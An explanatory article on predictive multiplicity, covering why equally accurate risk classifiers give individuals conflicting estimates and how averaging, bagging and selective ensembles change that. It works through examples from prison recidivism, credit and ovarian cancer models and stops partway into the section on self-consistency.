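# Averaging over equally good classifiers: what ensembles do to individual risk estimates

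## Equally good models and the person they disagree about

A risk classifier is a statistical model that uses recorded facts about a person to estimate a probability, such as the probability that a tumour is malignant, that a borrower will default, or that a released prisoner will go back to prison. Developers can usually build several models, sometimes thousands, that perform equally well over a whole population but give the same person quite different probabilities. The most familiar remedy is an ensemble, which combines the models by averaging their risk estimates or taking a majority vote. Whether the combined result is a sound basis for a decision about one person depends a good deal on why the models differed.

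### From features to a decision

The recorded facts are the model's features. RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, takes 43 of them. Twenty are fixed, such as the prisoner's age at the onset of criminal activity, and 23 can change during a sentence, such as level of education (Singh and Castillo, 2026, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*). RisCanvi is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). That number is the risk estimate, here the probability that the person will receive and begin a new prison sentence within five years of release. Thresholds on the estimate sort prisoners into low, medium and high risk. Staff use the risk level in evaluations that judges consider when a prisoner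 asks for parole.

Choosing a threshold is separate from choosing a model, and depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of 0.1, which is common in ovarian cancer diagnosis. At a risk of 0.1 there are nine benign tumours for every malignant one, so a doctor who recommends surgery at or above this threshold treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. The threshold also determines which disagreements between models affect the decision. Estimates of 0.3 and 0.7 lead to opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5 but to the same decision at 0.1.

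### Why the data leave models tied

Training a model means searching a class of candidates for one with a low loss, a measure of its errors on past cases. Past cases rarely identify a single best model. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), which reviews 80 papers, describes two ways information is lost. The recorded features leave out much of what produces an outcome, so people with identical records have different outcomes, and collecting more records of the same kind does not fix this. The sample is also finite, so it shows only approximately even the patterns that the features do capture. Many different models fit the remaining information about equally well.

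Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon Effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. In his simplest example, a linear regression may use only five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and generally many of the resulting equations have an error within 1% of the lowest, each with a different set of variables that seem to matter. He found the same effect in decision trees when he removed a random 2–3% of the training data. When he trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, he got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error on test data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concludes that an analyst cannot tell from a good fit which model generated the data.

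"Equally good" needs a definition before anyone can count such models. Two models are equally good if their measured performance on the task is statistically indistinguishable or differs by less than a stated tolerance. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best one:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the loss of model f, and L* is the lowest loss of any model in F. Nobody can list the whole set for neural networks, so researchers train many networks and keep those whose loss is within ε of the lowest they found. This gives them a sample of the set, which can miss the models that would disagree most.

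Breiman asked which account of the variables a scientist should believe when several equations fit. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) is about the people being classified. It defines predictive multiplicity as equally good models giving conflicting predictions for the same individuals. Its smallest illustration has 100 people and two yes/no features. The 25 people with neither feature and the 25 with both are negative cases, and the 50 with exactly one feature are positive. A linear classifier can get at most three of the four groups right, and there are four ways to do that, each wrong about a different group of 25. All four classifiers are therefore 75% accurate, but any two of them disagree about 50 people. Whichever of the four is used, every one of the 100 people would get the opposite label from at least one of the others.

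Real data can come close to this. Marx and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the COMPAS data, rearrest records that the news organisation ProPublica had used to study an American risk tool. One competing model was only one percentage point less accurate than the best model but changed the prediction for 17% of individuals. For 44% of individuals, at least one model within that margin contradicted the best model. Across their eight datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, this share ranged from 4% to 53%.

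The definition so far covers yes-or-no labels. Applying it to risk estimates also requires choosing how far apart two probabilities must be to conflict. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2023) note that this threshold may be 5% in one application and 30% in another, and they propose measures of the range of estimates a person can receive. They also show that models that agree on every person's label can still assign conflicting risks.

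### Where the differences come from

Developers make many choices between the raw data and a finished model, and Ganesh and colleagues sort these choices by how much the developer knows about their effect. Some are intentional, such as a penalty that the developer adds to reduce bias. Some are conventional, such as a popular architecture that nobody has compared with the alternatives. Some are arbitrary, and the standard example is the random seed, the number that fixes every "random" step in training. Most real choices mix the three. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) instead distinguishes variation in the data from variation in the model. Its method for finding equally good models covers both by resampling the training data with replacement (bootstrapping), varying the seeds and settings, and keeping every model with high accuracy.

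Models that differ only in their random seed can disagree about individual cases. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks that differed only in their starting weights, in the order of the training examples, or in dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool never exceeded half a percentage point, but the networks still disagreed about individual images. A larger Rashomon set, meaning more networks near the best accuracy, did not reliably bring more disagreement. Varying the starting weights often produced a smaller set than reshuffling the training examples did, yet the networks in it disagreed more. The number of near-best models is therefore a poor guide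 to how many people they would treat differently.

More training data reduces some of these differences but has little effect on others. Barreñada and colleagues estimated the risk of ovarian cancer for the same 100 patients with 59,400 models, using 594 ways of building the model and repeating each on 100 random training samples. These ways differed in the type of model, the handling of the variables, the definitions of measurements such as tumour size, and the hospital that supplied the training data. When only the training sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When the way of building the model varied too, the average span was still 0.39 with 10,000 training patients, and for one patient the span was 0.99. At a risk threshold of 0.1, an average of 11% of the models would have led to a different decision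 from the majority.

Average performance barely changed, with the models' mean AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random patient without it) staying at 0.92–0.93. But Barreñada and colleagues kept all 59,400 models, without a performance cutoff, so part of the 0.39 may come from weaker models. The larger training sets were also synthetic, generated from the records of about a thousand real patients. The difference between 0.04 and 0.39 is so large that neither limitation is likely to explain all of it.

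Singh and Castillo report much less disagreement. They built 78 simple scoring systems for the Catalan prison data, all similar in accuracy and in how evenly their errors were spread across groups. They then measured self-consistency, the probability that two models drawn at random from the set give a person the same label. It averaged 91%, although the weights inside the models varied widely. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people in the test set, and the disagreements were mostly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements helped. For instance, every model had to lower a prisoner's score for progress in rehabilitation, and a rule like that excludes many candidate models.

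This result is closer to the COMPAS figures than it looks. Self-consistency averages over pairs of models, while the 44% includes everyone for whom at least one model gives a different prediction; the comparable figure for Catalonia is about 30%. The figure also depends on how thoroughly one searches for models that disagree. When Marx and colleagues repeated their COMPAS analysis with 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions instead of searching over all linear classifiers, the 44% fell to 10%. A low figure from a convenient pool of models is therefore weak evidence that nobody's prediction depends on the choice of model.

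### Averages and votes

Averaging takes the mean of the ensemble members' risk estimates and, if a decision is needed, applies the threshold to that mean. Majority voting applies the threshold to each member's estimate and returns the most common label. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), on ensembles of decision trees, calls it soft voting to average the probabilities and choose the most likely class. The two rules always give the same label if every member outputs only 0 or 1, as decision trees do when grown until they classify the training data perfectly.

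Otherwise the average and the vote can lead to different decisions. Suppose three models estimate a person's risk at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90, and the threshold is 0.5. The average is 1.80/3 = 0.60, so the decision is positive. Two of the three estimates are below the threshold, so the vote is negative. The vote depends only on which side of the threshold each estimate falls, so the 0.90 counts for no more than a 0.51 would. In the average, one extreme estimate can outweigh two moderate ones. This is useful if the extreme model has picked up something real about the person but harmful if it is just overconfident, and the three numbers alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

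### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one of two standard ways to check risk estimates against what happened. Estimates are calibrated if each predicted risk matches the observed frequency among the people given it, so that 30% of the people given a risk of 0.3 have the outcome. This is a weaker property than it sounds. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a place where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who announces 50% every evening is calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who announces 0% or 100% and is always right. An average of calibrated estimates need not be calibrated.

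The Brier score separates the two. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

The forecaster who always announces 50% scores 0.25, since the squared error is 0.5² every day. The crystal ball scores 0. For a group of people who all have a calibrated estimate of p, the score is p(1 − p), so calibrated estimates near 0 or 1 score better than those near 0.5. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) also relies on the fact that no predictor has a lower expected Brier score than the true probabilities. If one model scores worse than another over the whole population, it therefore cannot give the true probabilities, though the better model may not give them either.

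### The risk that nobody observes

Both checks compare estimates with outcomes. Nobody observes a person's risk directly. Someone with an estimate of 0.3 either has the outcome or doesn't, and either result is compatible with a risk of 0.3 or 0.7.

More observations alone would not remove the difficulty. Dawid asks for the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The usual procedure is to pick some features, such as age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, find the people who match Sam on all of them, and take their death rate. Choosing different features changes the matching group, and so changes the risk. This is the reference class problem. Every person belongs to countless groups, each with its own rate. Adding features shrinks the group until only Sam is left, with no natural point at which to stop. Stern, a cardiovascular physician, describes the same problem in clinical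 practice in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010). Valid prediction methods that use different risk factors can give the same patient very different risks, and there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population.

Dawid writes of objective individual risks that "there are no such things", but he does not conclude that any number is as good as another. If two forecasters may use the same information, and both are calibrated within every subgroup that this information can pick out, their forecasts must come to agree in the long run. This result leaves the value for any single person open, because changing a few estimates does not affect a long-run frequency, and no method can guarantee forecasts that are calibrated in this way. Still, if two models use the same features and keep disagreeing, at least one of them falls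 short of what those features allow. Models that use different features can disagree while each is right about the groups it describes.

Dawid also works out how two forecasters' estimates relate when one has more information than the other. Among the people to whom the less informed forecaster gives 0.4, the better informed forecaster's estimates vary but average 0.4. We can therefore speak of a person's true risk relative to a stated set of features, meaning the frequency of the outcome among everyone who shares those features. Behzad and colleagues use "true risk" in roughly this way.

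### Two features, two models

In an invented example, each person has two independent features, a and b. Each feature is 1 for half of the population and 0 for the other half, so the four combinations are equally common. The true risk given both features is 0.1 when both are 0, 0.5 when exactly one is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. Model 1 uses only a, and Model 2 uses only b. Each outputs 0.3 when its feature is 0 and 0.7 when its feature is 1.

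| a | b | Share of people | True risk | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both models are calibrated. Model 1 gives a risk of 0.3 to the people with a = 0. Half of them have a true risk of 0.1 and half have 0.5, so 30% of the group have the outcome. Among the people to whom it gives 0.7, half have a true risk of 0.5 and half have 0.9, so 70% have the outcome. The same calculation holds for Model 2 with b in place of a.

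The two models also perform equally well. With a threshold of 0.5, each gives a negative label to a group in which 70% are negative and a positive label to a group in which 70% are positive, so both have an accuracy of 0.70. Both also have a Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. No overall measure of performance favors either model. Jessica Hullman, on the *Statistical Modeling* blog, describes a starker pair, two equally well calibrated predictors that are each perfect on one dimension of the outcome and uninformed on the other. She points out that which one is preferable depends on the decision somebody has to make.

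Yet the two models disagree about half the population, everyone for whom a and b differ. Two models with error rates of 30% can disagree about at most 60% of people, because exactly one of them is wrong wherever their yes-or-no labels differ. Models 1 and 2 are each right for 90% of the people they agree about, but for only half of those they disagree about.

A third model that used both features and output the true risks would have a Brier score of 0.17. Its accuracy would still be 0.70, because either label has a 50% chance of being wrong for a person whose true risk is 0.5. A developer who compared the three models on accuracy alone would see a tie and miss that the third model's risk estimates are better for everyone.

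Someone with a = 1 and b = 0 gets 0.7 from Model 1 and 0.3 from Model 2, so at a threshold of 0.5 the choice of model decides the outcome. The literature offers four responses. Averaging combines the models' estimates into one figure and bases the decision on it. Abstention returns no prediction where the models disagree, usually so that a person decides the case. Correction, which Behzad and colleagues test, uses the disagreement to find a group of people for whom at least one model is wrong on average, and adjusts the models until they nearly agree. The fourth response, which Watson-Daniels and colleagues favour, is to keep the estimates separate and report how much they differ for a person.

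## The case for averaging

The case for averaging is easiest to see with random seeds, because nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Suppose a lender trains a model with seed 7 and refuses an applicant, and an equally good model trained with seed 8 would have accepted her. The lender can't point to anything about the applicant that explains the refusal. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, found that for some students a classifier's output depended on the seed "instead of any specific input feature". Ganesh and colleagues call the models in a Rashomon set practically indistinguishable. There is no good reason to let one of these models, rather than another, decide such a case.

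Another criterion, such as fairness, could break the tie. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) describes much of the multiplicity literature as taking this approach, but instead reduces the variance between models. Adding a criterion can also create a tie. Long and colleagues give an example in which a classifier applies a cut-off to a single feature. One cut-off is the most accurate, but its error rates differ too much between two groups of people. Once the developer limits that difference, two other cut-offs tie for best, and people near them get opposite labels depending on which one the developer picks.

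Averaging avoids the choice. Write f_ξ(x) for the risk estimate that a model trained with seed ξ gives a person with features x. The average over all seeds is

p̄(x) = E_ξ[ f_ξ(x) ]

The average prediction over all seeds, p̄(x), is a fixed number for each person once the data and the rest of the training procedure are fixed. Usually no single model predicts exactly this number. Two lenders who used the same data and procedure but different seeds would have the same p̄(x), and so would have to treat the applicant alike. Nobody can train a model for every seed, so an ensemble of M models estimates p̄(x), as a poll estimates a share of the electorate. The argument doesn't require p̄(x) to be the person's true risk. It covers only the choices that the developer averages over, and a different architecture or training set would generally give a different p̄(x).

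### How quickly the seed stops mattering

Suppose one person's estimates from separately seeded models have variance σ². The seeds are independent, so the variances add, and the sum of M estimates has variance Mσ². Averaging divides the sum by M, which divides its variance by M² and leaves σ²/M. The standard deviation falls as 1/√M, so an ensemble of 100 models has a tenth of a single model's standard deviation.

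Suppose a person's estimates roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the threshold is 0.5. Then 63% of single models label this person positive and 37% negative, so two models disagree 2 × 0.63 × 0.37 = 47% of the time. With ensembles of 10 models, the standard deviation falls to 0.047, about 85% of ensembles label the person positive, and two ensembles disagree 25% of the time. With ensembles of 100, the threshold is more than three standard deviations from the mean, and two ensembles disagree less than one time in a thousand.

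For a person whose mean is 0.505, however, two ensembles of 100 disagree 47% of the time, exactly as often as two single models do for the person at 0.55. Averaging 100 models cuts the standard deviation to a tenth, but this person's mean is also a tenth as far from the threshold, so the two effects cancel. The number of members needed for a given level of agreement grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so it takes ensembles of 10,000 to reach the same agreement for this person as ensembles of 100 reach for the person at 0.55.

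| Members per ensemble | Standard deviation of the average | Disagreement, mean 0.55 | Disagreement, mean 0.505 | People in dispute, whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 47% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.047 | 25% | 50% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.1% | 47% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | under 0.1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0015 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The last column gives the share of people whom two ensembles would label differently if mean risks were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each person's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.15. This share falls much more slowly than the column for the person at 0.55. Nearly all the people labeled differently have mean risks within one or two standard deviations of the threshold, and the standard deviation of an ensemble's estimate shrinks only as 1/√M. Using a hundred times as many members therefore reduces the number of disputed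 labels only to a tenth. A developer who reports that averaging "removed" the arbitrariness has probably measured it for people whose mean risks were not close to the threshold.

Supporters of averaging can answer that the people whose labels can still change are close cases. Two single models' risk estimates for a person typically differ by around 0.2 (the standard deviation of the difference is 0.15 × √2), while those of two ensembles of 100 models differ by around 0.02. The label of the person at 0.505 may still flip, but both ensembles report nearly the same risk, and anyone who sees the number can tell that it is close to the threshold. This reply is much weaker when the person affected, or the official deciding the case, sees only the label. Selective ensembles address this problem by returning no label when their members are too evenly divided.

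Majority voting also becomes more stable as models are added, but more slowly than averaging, because a vote ignores how far each estimate is from the threshold. For the person at 0.55, two majority votes among 101 models disagree about 0.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for averages of the same size. Voting needs about 50% more models to match averaging in this case.

Long and colleagues prove a version of this that assumes no normal distribution. Take two ensembles of m models each, all trained on the same data by the same randomised procedure and weighted equally. The probability that their averages for a given person differ by ν or more is at most

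4 · exp(−ν²m / 2)

The bound is loose because it has to hold even if the members' estimates are all 0s and 1s. It requires about 880 members to guarantee with 95% confidence that two averages are within 0.1 of each other, whereas 18 would be enough under the normal approximation above. But the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of people, so about 2,700 members are enough to give the same guarantee for 10,000 people at once.

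Long and colleagues' result about labels also assumes that the ensembles rarely give anyone an estimate close to 0.5. The bound includes the chance of such an estimate as a separate term, which does not fall as members are added. The person at 0.505 is an example of this problem. They support the assumption by observing that the single models in their experiments mostly output scores near 0 or 1, but that doesn't establish it for the ensembles. If half the members give someone a score near 0 and the other half a score near 1, their average is near 0.5.

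### What averaging does to squared error

So far averaging has only made the answer more repeatable, and a repeatable answer can still be wrong. A short piece of algebra, known as the ambiguity decomposition, connects the disagreement between members to the accuracy of their average. For one person with outcome y, let the members' estimates be p₁, …, p_M and their average p̄. Each member's error splits into two parts:

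pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(p̄ − y) times the average of (pᵢ − p̄), and that average is zero by the definition of p̄. This leaves

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the averaged estimate equals the average of the members' squared errors minus the variance of their estimates. This holds for every person and every outcome, whether or not the members are independent. Averaged over a population, it means that the ensemble's Brier score equals the members' mean Brier score minus the mean variance of their estimates.

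In the two-feature example, Model 1 and Model 2 each had a Brier score of 0.21. They give the same estimates for half the population, where the spread is zero. For the other half, one gives 0.3 and the other 0.7, each 0.2 from the average of 0.5, so the spread is 0.2² = 0.04. The mean spread over everyone is 0.02, so the average should score 0.21 − 0.02 = 0.19. A direct calculation confirms this, since the average scores 0.13 on the half with two equal features and 0.25 on the half with unequal features. The whole improvement comes from the people the models disagree about, on whom each model alone scores 0.29. The average still scores worse than the true risks, which score 0.17.

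The decomposition compares the average with the typical member, and the best member can beat both. But if all members have the same Brier score, the typical member is also the best, so the average beats every member unless they agree about everybody. The improvement comes from the same disagreement that makes it troubling to choose between the models. If the members' scores are only within a tolerance ε of the best, the average is still sure to beat the best member whenever the mean spread exceeds ε.

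Averaging has a lower expected squared error than drawing one model at random, which is sometimes proposed as the fair alternative because every model then has an equal chance. A person's expected estimate is p̄ either way. By the decomposition, however, the lottery's expected squared error is the mean of the members' errors, which exceeds the error of the average by exactly the spread. Ganesh and colleagues note that deliberate randomness can still help where many organisations' systems behave alike, since otherwise the same people may be turned down everywhere. For example, if every lender used the same average and threshold, an applicant just below the threshold would be turned down by all of them.

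None of this carries over to accuracy, which depends only on which side of the threshold an estimate falls. Combining models can raise accuracy a great deal, but it can also lower it. The four linear classifiers of Marx and colleagues were each wrong about a different quarter of the population, so a majority vote among them is right about everyone, which no single linear classifier could be. Now suppose three models classify five people. All three are right about two of them, and each model is right about only one of the other three, a different one for each model. Each model is then 60% accurate, but the majority vote is only 40% accurate. If the models output 0s and 1s as risk estimates, averaging them still improves the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.27.

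### Averaging over the training data

A developer can also average over chance differences in whose records are in the training set. Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating), which Breiman proposed in 1996, draws many random "bags" of records from the training data, trains a model on each, and averages the models. Each model can be trained with a different seed, so the same average covers both sources of chance. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, studied how much the result can depend on any one record.

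They call a training procedure (ε, δ)-stable if, for every data set of n records and every person x, removing a record changes the estimate for x by more than ε for at most a fraction δ of the records. Let p be the probability that a given record is in a bag. Their main theorem is that bagging is (ε, δ)-stable whenever

δε² ≥ 1/(4(n − 1)) · p/(1 − p)

The formula holds under mild conditions. The models' outputs must lie between 0 and 1, as risk estimates do. The method of drawing bags must treat all records alike and include each record in some bags but not others, and one record's presence in a bag must not make another's more likely. The data and the model can be of any kind, however erratic the model is. The formula applies to the ideal case of infinitely many bags.

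With bags of half the data, p/(1 − p) is 1. The theorem then implies that, for any given person, at most about 25 training records would each change the estimate by more than 0.1 if removed, whether the data set has a thousand records or a million. With the standard bootstrap, where a bag contains about 63% of the distinct records, the figure is about 43. The limit exists because a record can change the average only if the bags that contain it give different estimates from the bags that don't. Estimates between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4 across bags, and this limits the combined influence of all n records, so only a few can have a large influence.

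The guarantee holds for most records, but not necessarily all. Soloff and colleagues give the example of a training procedure that memorises its data, outputting 1 for anyone whose record is in the bag and 0 for everyone else. If each bag contains half the records, someone in the training data gets a bagged estimate of 0.5, which drops to 0 when their record is removed. They prove that no general guarantee can rule this out, and that for bags drawn without replacement their theorem is as strong as possible, up to a constant factor.

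The number of bags is a more practical limit. The general bound comes close to the ideal case only with about as many bags as training records, which Soloff and colleagues call "typically unrealistic". With 100 bags and an extra 5% of exceptions allowed, the bound adds about 0.3 to the permitted change, which makes it of little use at a threshold. Ordinary models do better than this worst case. In a simulation with 500 records and 200 features, Soloff and colleagues found that removing a record often changed a logistic regression's estimates far more than those of the bagged version. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the theorem from one changed record to any number of them, but changing a few records alters a sample much less than drawing a new one does.

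### Ensembles of fairness-corrected models

Long and colleagues tested averaging in a setting where the random seed mattered a great deal. They trained ten baseline classifiers that differed only in their seeds, then applied standard methods for reducing the difference in error rates between groups. One data set came from ENEM, the Brazilian college entrance exam, and the task was to predict which of two score bands a student's humanities result fell into. The groups were defined by race, and the experiments used 50,000 of the 1.4 million records. The corrections worked by the usual measures, reducing the average gap between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell from 67% to 66%.

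Some of the corrections also made individual scores much less consistent from one seed to another. On ENEM, two of the methods reduced the spread for the half of students whose scores varied least and greatly increased it for the other half. In a similar student-performance task, predictions after correction were consistent for roughly half the students and close to a coin flip for 20%. The fairness and accuracy figures did not show this inconsistency. Correction doesn't always cause it, since the models from one other method agreed on 90% of the cases.

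Long and colleagues took corrected models with a group gap of 0.04 and high spread, and averaged them in ensembles of 1 to 30. For each size, they built ten ensembles and measured the standard deviation of each student's score across the ten. Among the students with the most spread, this standard deviation fell to the level of the uncorrected baseline at 30 models on ENEM and at 17 on a data set of American high-school students. The group gap stayed low, but they have no proof that it always will, because an average of models that each satisfy a fairness constraint may not satisfy it.

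"The level of the baseline" means the spread between single uncorrected models, which is not zero. It took 30 models to remove the spread that the correction had added. If the 1/√M rule held exactly, the correction had multiplied the standard deviation for these students by about five and a half. The experiment is good evidence that averaging steadies scores at close to the theoretical rate. It is weaker evidence about decisions, because it did not measure how often two ensembles put a student on opposite sides of the threshold.

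### Predictions that change when a model is updated

Organisations retrain their models as new data arrive, and each update reverses some individual predictions. The share of people whose predicted label changes, called predictive churn, can be far larger than the change in accuracy. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, which may change between 1% and 19% of the labels.

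Researchers trained small neural networks to predict income, credit default and mortgage approval, then compared the effects of changing the random seed and changing the amount of training data. Among networks that differed only in their seeds, between 2.1% and 5.3% of people received conflicting labels, depending on the data set. A small update, from 95% of the training data to all of it, changed the labels of 0.7% to 2.9% of people, and a large update, from half the data to all of it, changed 4.2% to 5.8%. Of the people whose labels changed in the small update, 73% to 85% also received conflicting labels from networks with different seeds, compared with 47% to 68% for the large update. Averaging over seeds should therefore protect many of the people whose labels would change in a small update, but a smaller share of those affected by a large one.

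Two remedies that need less computation than averaging look unpromising in the same study. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that any two models drawn from the same randomised procedure have the same expected churn against a later model, so deploying a model trained with a different seed does not reduce churn on average. They also tested networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty. Such networks, when trained with different seeds, gave conflicting predictions for about 10% to 14% of people, and on every data set this share was higher than for ordinary networks.

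Direct comparisons favour ensembles. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) proposes softening the training labels to reduce churn, but reports that a plain ensemble beat both this method and the others tested on accuracy and churn. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) attributes most of the benefit to the higher accuracy of ensembles and only some of it to their lower variance. Two classifiers cannot disagree more often than the sum of their error rates, so higher accuracy lowers the limit on churn. This weakens the churn results as evidence for the argument from arbitrariness, since any method that improved accuracy as much would lower the limit equally.

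*Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) retrained models on new samples of the data for nine chemistry benchmarks. Retraining changed 8.0% to 21.8% of the predictions, while overall accuracy changed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. Bagging cut this churn by 40% to 54% on every benchmark without reducing accuracy. That is about what a small ensemble should achieve, since by the square-root rule three members should cut the number of disputed cases by 42% and five by 55%. Ensembles that vary only the seed don't average over this source of churn, because all their members are trained on the same data.

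An ensemble of M models takes M times as much computation to train and to use for prediction, and under the square-root rule each further reduction in churn takes more computation than the last. The chemistry study found a partial way around this by training two networks together, each on its own bootstrap sample, with a penalty for disagreement between them. Using the computation of two models, this method cut churn by a further 45% at the median compared with bagging two separate networks, and it ranked level with a bag of five.

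## The case for averaging only where the models agree

Averaging gives a stable label to someone very close to the threshold only if the ensemble is very large. A developer who can train only ten or twenty models could instead return a label only when the vote is decisive, and leave the other cases to a person.

### How a selective ensemble decides

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2022), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, turned this idea into a procedure with a guarantee:

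1. Train n models with the same training procedure, drawing a new random seed for each.
2. Count the models' votes for each label for the person in question, and keep the two highest counts, n_A and n_B.
3. Calculate how likely n_A + n_B fair coin flips are to split at least this unevenly, in either direction. This is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test.
4. If the p-value is at most α, return the label with the most votes. Otherwise abstain.

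The coin flips represent the case in which the two labels are equally common among all the models the procedure could produce. The test counts majorities for either label because nobody specified in advance which one should be more common. Black and colleagues set α to 0.05 in their main experiments.

At that significance level, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a 5–0 vote has a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Six is the smallest workable size, since a 6–0 vote has a p-value of 0.031. With ten members, a 9–1 vote passes (0.021) and an 8–2 vote fails (0.109). With 20 members, 15 votes are enough.

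The guarantee is about the majority label, meaning the label that most of the models the procedure could produce would give this person. For any person, a selective ensemble returns a different label with probability at most α. An ensemble that always abstained would satisfy this too, so the guarantee means little without the abstention rate. If β is an upper bound on the average abstention rate, then the probability that two selective ensembles give different outputs for a random person is at most

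2(α + β)

A label from one ensemble and an abstention from the other count as different outputs here. Each ensemble can depart from the majority label by returning another label, with probability at most α, or by abstaining, with probability at most β. The two outputs can differ only if at least one ensemble departs, so adding these probabilities for both ensembles gives the bound, 2(α + β). The bound is loose, since with α = 0.05 and an abstention rate of 2.4% it allows the outputs to differ for up to 15% of people.

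Contradictions are much rarer than that. Even when the procedure's models split exactly evenly on someone, an ensemble of 20 returns each label only 2% of the time, so about one pair of ensembles in 1,200 would contradict each other. But whether the person gets an answer at all can still vary. If 75% of models would label someone positive, an ensemble of 20 returns a label 62% of the time, and in 47% of pairs one ensemble returns a label while the other abstains. The seeds have almost no effect on which label this person gets, but a large effect on whether a machine or a human handles the case.

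### Results on seven data sets

Black and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tabular records and two sets of images. For each tabular set they trained 500 neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They then drew 24 single networks, or built 24 ensembles, and compared all 276 pairs. A test case is inconsistent if any pair disagrees about it.

| Data set | Inconsistent, single models | Inconsistent, plain ensembles of 20 | Abstention, selective ensembles of 10 | Abstention, selective ensembles of 20 |
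|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit (loan applicants) | 57.0% | 15.5% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Warfarin (drug doses) | 9.8% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Adult (incomes) | 8.7% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese Credit (card defaults) | 8.2% | 2.1% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 6.0% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

No two selective ensembles contradicted each other on any test case in any of the seven data sets. Ensembles of five abstained on every case, so this result is meaningful only for the larger ones, which abstained on few cases outside German Credit. On the two image sets, ensembles of 20 abstained on 3.6% and 1.9% of cases. German Credit has only 1,000 records, which probably explains why its networks disagreed so much.

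On each tabular dataset, selective ensembles of 20 models abstain on a share of people close to the share on whom plain ensembles of that size contradict each other. Selective ensembles seem to replace contradictions with referrals almost one for one.

On German Credit, plain ensembles of 20 labeled 74.7% of applicants correctly. Selective ensembles labeled 66.4% correctly and abstained on 16.5%. The difference of 8.3 percentage points is about half of 16.5%, so the withheld labels would have been right about half the time, no better than a coin flip on a yes-or-no question. The same calculation gives about half for Adult and Taiwanese Credit.

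Black and colleagues also trained networks whose training data differed by a single record. On German Credit, 26% of applicants got different predictions from different networks. Selective ensembles of 20 networks again removed every contradiction, this time abstaining on 7.9% of applicants.

### A reliable majority can still be narrow

The binomial test becomes easier to pass as the ensemble grows. With 1,000 members, a majority of 532 to 468 is enough. With enough members, a selective ensemble almost never abstains and becomes a majority vote, so its abstentions result from having too few members.

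*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* objects to the method on this ground. If the vote is nearly even, the majority label can be reliable, in the sense that other ensembles would return it too, and the decision can still be arbitrary. The alternative it proposes is to abstain whenever self-consistency is low, however many models there are. The developer trains B models, each on a bootstrap sample of the training data, and counts B₀ votes for one label and B₁ for the other. The estimate of self-consistency is

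1 − 2·B₀·B₁ / (B(B − 1))

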